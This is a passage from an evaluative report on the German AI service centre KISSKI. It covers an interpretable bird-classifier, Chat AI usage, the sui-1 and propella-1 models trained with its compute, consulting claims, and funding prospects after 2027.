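KISSKI has also supported research at L3S on explainable AI. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser et al., 2025) presents an image classifier that people should be able to check. Three of the six authors, including Rosenhahn, work at L3S and LUH's Institute for Information Processing, and the other three work at Intel. The paper acknowledges KISSKI grant 01IS22093C. GWDG's Chat AI paper lists parts A and B of the same grant, so C is probably the Hannover part.

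The researchers first train an ordinary neural network, which recognises many visual features but combines them in ways that people cannot follow. An optimisation step then selects a small number of features and assigns the same number of them to each class. In one test with bird species, the model used 50 features in total and five for each species. Finally, the researchers retrain the network so that the features fit their new role. To classify a picture, the model adds up how strongly it detects each species' features and chooses the species with the highest total.

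Norrenbrock and colleagues also force many similar classes to share all their features except one, so that the difference between them is easy to see. For example, their model distinguishes two species of cowbird by a red eye. A person can check this rule before anyone uses the model, and then see whether the model found the eye in a given photograph.

Sometimes the eye is hard to see. The model can then give a group of similar black birds instead of guessing one species. To decide how large the group should be, the researchers use conformal prediction, a method that measures the model's errors on labelled images set aside for this purpose. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the method guarantees:

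P(correct class is in the group) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.1, the group contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. For an unclear skin lesion, such a model might similarly give a doctor three possible diagnoses and show which feature would have to be clearer to narrow them down.

CHiQPM keeps 99% of the accuracy of comparable networks that give no explanations. If such a network were right in 90% of cases, CHiQPM would be right in about 89% (own arithmetic). For a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis, an explanation may well be worth losing one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the researchers more than halved the remaining gap in accuracy.

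The guarantee applies only if new images resemble the ones used to set it up, so a new scanner or a different group of patients could invalidate it. It is also an average, so the model could be right more often than guaranteed on easy cases and less often on difficult ones. The researchers acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure how understandable a model is, and they rely on indirect measures such as the number of features per class. Birds and everyday photographs are a reasonable first test, but a hospital would still have to find out whether the selected features make sense to its doctors.

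## How far has the project got?

KISSKI set out to build a working service centre, run free pilot projects with small firms and start-ups, and do research to improve its services. Yahyapour (2024), in *KI Infrastrukturen*, named scalability, data management and portability as research topics. The service centre clearly exists, and the best evidence is how many people use Chat AI.

### Users, consultations and courses

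Chat AI started as a prototype in late 2023. By September 2025, more than 700,000 people at 400 institutions were using GWDG's AI services, according to GWDG's *AI for all universities*. This figure covers all the generative AI services, including those for speech and images. Kunkel put average use at one request per user per day, which would be about 700,000 requests a day. Neither source defines "user". If the 700,000 includes everyone who has ever logged in, far fewer people use the services regularly.

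The team behind this had five people handling development, operation and support in April 2025, according to Boehme (2025) in *Die KI-Services der GWDG*. In July 2026, the Academic Cloud (2026) announced that all nine public universities and colleges in Schleswig-Holstein would use Chat AI until at least the end of the year. The University of Marburg's library has scheduled an online talk on the service, *KI reflektiert einsetzen* (2026), for 8 December 2026.

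The figures for advice are harder to interpret. Kunkel counted 1,000 use cases, which he described as "supported" on one slide and "implemented" on another. Six months later, Safenreider (2026), in *KI Services*, gave the same number for project consultations and support services combined. Safenreider's wording is more believable, since 1,000 finished applications would be a huge output for a project of this size. But under that wording, even a short exchange with the support team might count.

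KISSKI does not appear to have published totals for courses, participants or GPU-hours. The federal government's answer to parliament in March 2023 was too early to include any. Other centres publish some of these numbers. For example, hessian.AISC held 18 live courses in 2025, according to its page *Team AI Service Center*. KISSKI's 184 training GPUs could supply about 1.6 million GPU-hours a year running continuously (own arithmetic). It is unknown how much of this capacity went to hospitals, energy companies or start-ups.

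### sui-1, a summariser that cites its sources

The best-documented case is ellamind, a German AI company that trained two sets of language models on KISSKI's computers. One of them, sui-1, has 24 billion weights and summarises long documents. After a claim, it cites the source sentence that should support it, so a civil servant who reads that infrastructure spending will rise by 12% can look up where the figure comes from.

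Few existing summaries have such citations, and writing thousands by hand would cost too much. Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026), in *sui-1*, therefore had another AI model write the training examples:

1. A program gave every sentence in a document an eight-character code, calculated from the sentence's text.
2. A leading commercial model, which the researchers do not name, summarised the document and put the code of a supporting sentence after its claims. It worked through very long documents in sections and then merged the results.
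3. A program checked that the cited codes existed in the document. About 95% of the summaries passed.
4. Further filters removed summaries with empty phrases, or with all their citations bunched together.
5. The researchers trained Mistral Small 3.2, an existing open model, on the remaining 22,152 examples.

Only the summaries are synthetic. The documents come from the German parliament, the web and Wikipedia, and about three quarters of the examples are in German. In a tenth of the examples, the instructions call for information that the document does not contain, presumably to teach the model not to invent it. Training used four H100 GPUs, which is one KISSKI node.

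The check in step 3 catches a code that doesn't exist, but not a real sentence that is unrelated to the claim.

### How good the summaries are

To test sui-1, the researchers had an AI judge answer yes or no to five questions about each summary. The table shows the percentage of summaries that passed on each question, and the overall score is the average of those five percentages.

| Model | No unsupported facts | Main points covered | Specific | Format | Instructions followed | Overall |
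|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed commercial model | 95.8 | 70.5 | 98.9 | 92.6 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| sui-1 | 90.5 | 60.0 | 97.9 | 89.5 | 83.2 | 84.2 |
| sui-1, compressed | 88.4 | 51.6 | 97.9 | 92.6 | 74.7 | 81.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91.6 | 36.8 | 91.6 | 14.7 | 43.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.5 | 22.1 | 91.6 | 17.9 | 37.9 | 52.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 90.5 | 12.6 | 93.7 | 13.7 | 38.9 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 4.2 | 67.4 | 41.1 | 20.0 | 42.7 |

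sui-1 is far ahead of the open models overall, even of Llama, which is almost three times as large. Nearly all of the lead comes from format, coverage and following instructions. On unsupported facts, sui-1 does exactly as well as the Mistral model it is based on, and the judge still found a problem in about one summary in ten.

None of the five questions covers whether the cited sentence supports the claim, although providing that support is the model's main purpose. In one of the researchers' sample summaries, one of the five bullet points has no citation. KISSKI's *ellamind summarizer* describes every statement as traceable to a specific place in the source, which is too strong a claim.

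The test was also small. Droste and colleagues give its size as 225 documents, but a score such as 97.9% is impossible with 225 yes-or-no answers. All the scores for the individual questions are possible with 95 documents (own arithmetic). If the test used 95, sui-1 and the commercial model differ by only five in the number of summaries with unsupported facts.

The researchers acknowledge that an AI judge can have systematic biases and that sui-1 may perform worse in other languages or specialised fields. The test examples also came from the same process as the training examples, which favours sui-1. The open models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

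KISSKI says that the public sector already uses sui-1, but it does not name any authority that does. Public-sector staff would still have to read the cited sentences, but that is much quicker than searching a 100-page document.

### propella-1, a tool for sorting training data

Developers of language models usually filter their training texts by a single quality score, often for educational value. This can exclude a demanding legal analysis because it is not written like a textbook, and keep a clear explanation that is really an advertisement. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) presents three small models that instead label each text for 18 properties, including depth of reasoning, commercial bias, personal data and the industry the text is about. A developer could use these labels to select well-reasoned medical texts without personal data, for example.

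Anyone can use the labels the researchers have published for more than three billion documents. The labels show large differences in quality between sources. Among German texts, 21.4% of those from PDF files were rated excellent, compared with 2.4% of those from a large collection of web pages.

On 3,000 test documents, the largest propella-1 model reached an agreement score of 0.779 out of 1 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, higher than the much larger general-purpose models in the test. Both AI models could make the same mistakes, so a high score does not prove that the labels are correct. Idahl and colleagues had not yet tested whether a language model trained on the filtered texts is better, which they call the ultimate measure of the labels' usefulness.

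### L3S's part in the two models

KISSKI lists the ellamind case under L3S on its home page and credits L3S with using the training platform for both models, sui-1 and propella-1. Neither model's paper mentions L3S. The sui-1 paper lists four researchers, all affiliated only with ellamind. The propella-1 paper lists the same four, with LUH as a second affiliation for Maximilian Idahl.

Idahl is probably the reason for the L3S label. As a doctoral candidate, Idahl had already used KISSKI's computers to train a model that reviews scientific papers, according to KISSKI's *Testimonials*. The sui-1 paper also acknowledges part C of the KISSKI grant, which is probably Hannover's. This is good evidence that a Hannover researcher helped develop the models with KISSKI's support, but it does not show that L3S as an institution designed or supervised them. Droste and colleagues credit the idea for the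 sentence codes to two people at the consulting firm PwC.

KISSKI provided only part of the computing power. In both papers, the researchers thank the centre for "additional" computing resources, and the propella-1 paper also lists two European supercomputers, LEONARDO and MareNostrum 5. Training each propella-1 model took only a few hours on four H100s, but labelling one batch of about 500 million documents took three and a half hours on 3,936 A100s. KISSKI has 140 A100s for training, so this batch must have run elsewhere.

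### L3S's results with companies

L3S also reports results from its consulting. The most specific result is in process optimisation, where Rosenhahn says efficiency rose "by up to 20 percent" because companies cut waste, energy use, CO₂ emissions and production time. L3S does not name the companies or say how efficient they were before, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

"Up to" also means that 20% was the best result, and it is unclear what it is 20% of. If a factory cut its scrap from 5% to 4% of production, the gain in efficiency could be given as 20% less scrap or as about 1% more usable products.

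In another project, L3S introduced anomaly detection in process plants to recognise stoppages, damage and dangerous situations. L3S calls this successful but does not report how many faults the system found or how many false alarms it raised. Another client used explainable AI to make its decisions more transparent and comply with EU regulations. L3S does not name the regulations, but they probably include the EU's AI Act. Explanations can help with compliance but rarely guarantee it on their own.

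L3S does not say which of these projects, if any, came through KISSKI. It describes the process optimisation as work done "in the past", so some of it may be older than the service centre. The results would be much more convincing if L3S named one client and gave measurements from before and after the work.

### Computing time for founders

L3S has also agreed to provide AI infrastructure for founders in the fellowship programme of MISSION KI, a national initiative for AI and the data economy. Fellows can apply for free, fast-track access to high-performance computing and software, according to L3S's *New Partners*.

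L3S does not say whose computers the founders use. KISSKI is a plausible supplier because it already offers start-ups free computing time, and L3S has no machines of its own in the consortium. But L3S could also use other computers in Hannover, so the agreement is not clear evidence of KISSKI's work. The number of founders who have received access does not seem to be public either.

### Other users

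With ellamind, KISSKI's home page, success stories and testimonials describe about 15 separate cases. Three of them concern medicine or energy:

- The district of Oberallgäu looked for roofs without solar panels.
- Data Lingua, a start-up still in its early stages, got advice on the AI Act and the approval of medical devices.
- A medical professional searches genetic data for pathogens such as Babesia, a blood parasite.

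The last of these is the Lyme disease research described in KISSKI's news item *AI-Powered Pathogen Detection*. The researcher reports a method much more accurate than published ones, but does not give figures. Despite the title, the plan to use a language-model architecture on the genetic data is still at a "very early conceptual" stage. So far the main benefit has been computing power and memory.

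Another user, Nuancebit, trains software to detect drones near prisons and critical infrastructure, which fits KISSKI's name. FloodWaive develops flood forecasts. The Federal Environment Agency has built simple prototypes for handling objections in the search for a final repository site. Researchers in Bremen analyse news about climate change, and a student in Göttingen classified around 90,000 Chinese petitions. Most of the remaining users are from universities and use Chat AI for teaching, programming or research.

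No hospital or power grid operator appears in the cases KISSKI has published. KISSKI chose which cases to publish, and some hospitals or grid operators may use it without wanting publicity. Still, after four years, one would expect at least one case from the two sectors the centre was built for. In one testimonial, Manfred Steger of a Bavarian institute for early education and media skills asked for examples that people can try with two or three clicks.

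### Was the first phase a "complete success"?

In an August 2025 announcement published by Silicon Saxony, the research ministry judged the first phase of all four centres favourably, though KISSKI's still had more than four months to run. The ministry gave no figures to support this judgement, and it had little reason to be critical because it was announcing the next round of the same programme. It also listed LAION-5B, a collection of images with captions, as a language model, so it may not have reviewed the work carefully.

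The praise is justified for Chat AI. KISSKI was supposed to find out how to set up a secure AI service, and it built one that hundreds of institutions use. The research has also produced results, including Chat AI's own software and the image classifier from Hannover.

There is less evidence about small firms. The published cases include four companies or start-up teams (ellamind, Nuancebit, FloodWaive and Data Lingua), and Göttingen University's start-up centre reports that its teams use KISSKI too. These accounts don't include how much money or time the support saved, or whether a product reached the market because of it. There is even less evidence of results in medicine and energy, so "complete" is an overstatement. There appears to be no public independent evaluation of KISSKI, and no public numerical targets from 2022 to evaluate it against.

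### Who pays after 2027?

KISSKI is funded until December 2027, but the funding for its most popular service, Chat AI, was less secure. In December 2025 the Academic Cloud (2025) told users that KISSKI paid for Chat AI and the other AI services, and that this funding was certain only until 30 June 2026. Lower Saxony had agreed to pay for many other Academic Cloud services in 2026, but not the AI services. GWDG kept these running after June but does not seem to have explained who pays for them.

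Contracts bring in some money. In April 2025 GWDG charged organisations at least 250 euros a month for access to OpenAI's models, to cover Microsoft's bill and GWDG's own administrative costs. The fee does not pay for the models that run on KISSKI's own computers.

Kunkel has proposed a larger solution, a basic AI service for all 3.6 million students and staff at German universities. He expects each of them to send ten requests a day in future and estimates the cost over six years:

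| | Million euros per year |
|---|---|
| Computers | 3.0 |
| Running costs | 1.0 |
| Eight employees | 0.8 |
| Total | 4.8 |

This is only 1.33 euros per person per year, but Kunkel calls it the minimum, and it looks low. His plan needs 1,440 GPUs, so each can cost at most 12,500 euros, including its share of the server. If the 10 million euros or more for KISSKI's computing resources paid for all 268 of its main GPUs, they cost about 37,000 euros each, although the sum probably also covers storage and other equipment. Eight employees also seem few, since the present service already needed five.

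The proposal has attracted interest outside Göttingen. DH.NRW's *KI Grundversorgung fuer Hochschulen als Verbundaufgabe* (2025), a paper from North Rhine-Westphalia, describes it as one of two strategies that have received particular attention; the other comes from state projects there. But Kunkel still had no funding for his plan in September 2025, and there is no sign of a decision since.

Even if he gets the money, it will not cover everything KISSKI does, because the plan is for universities and schools and leaves out computing for research. Hospitals, energy companies and start-ups would need another arrangement, perhaps through HammerHAI, the European AI Factory. The pathogen researcher, who has no outside funding, says free access to KISSKI is the only way to continue the work. KISSKI has not announced what such users will have to pay from 2028.
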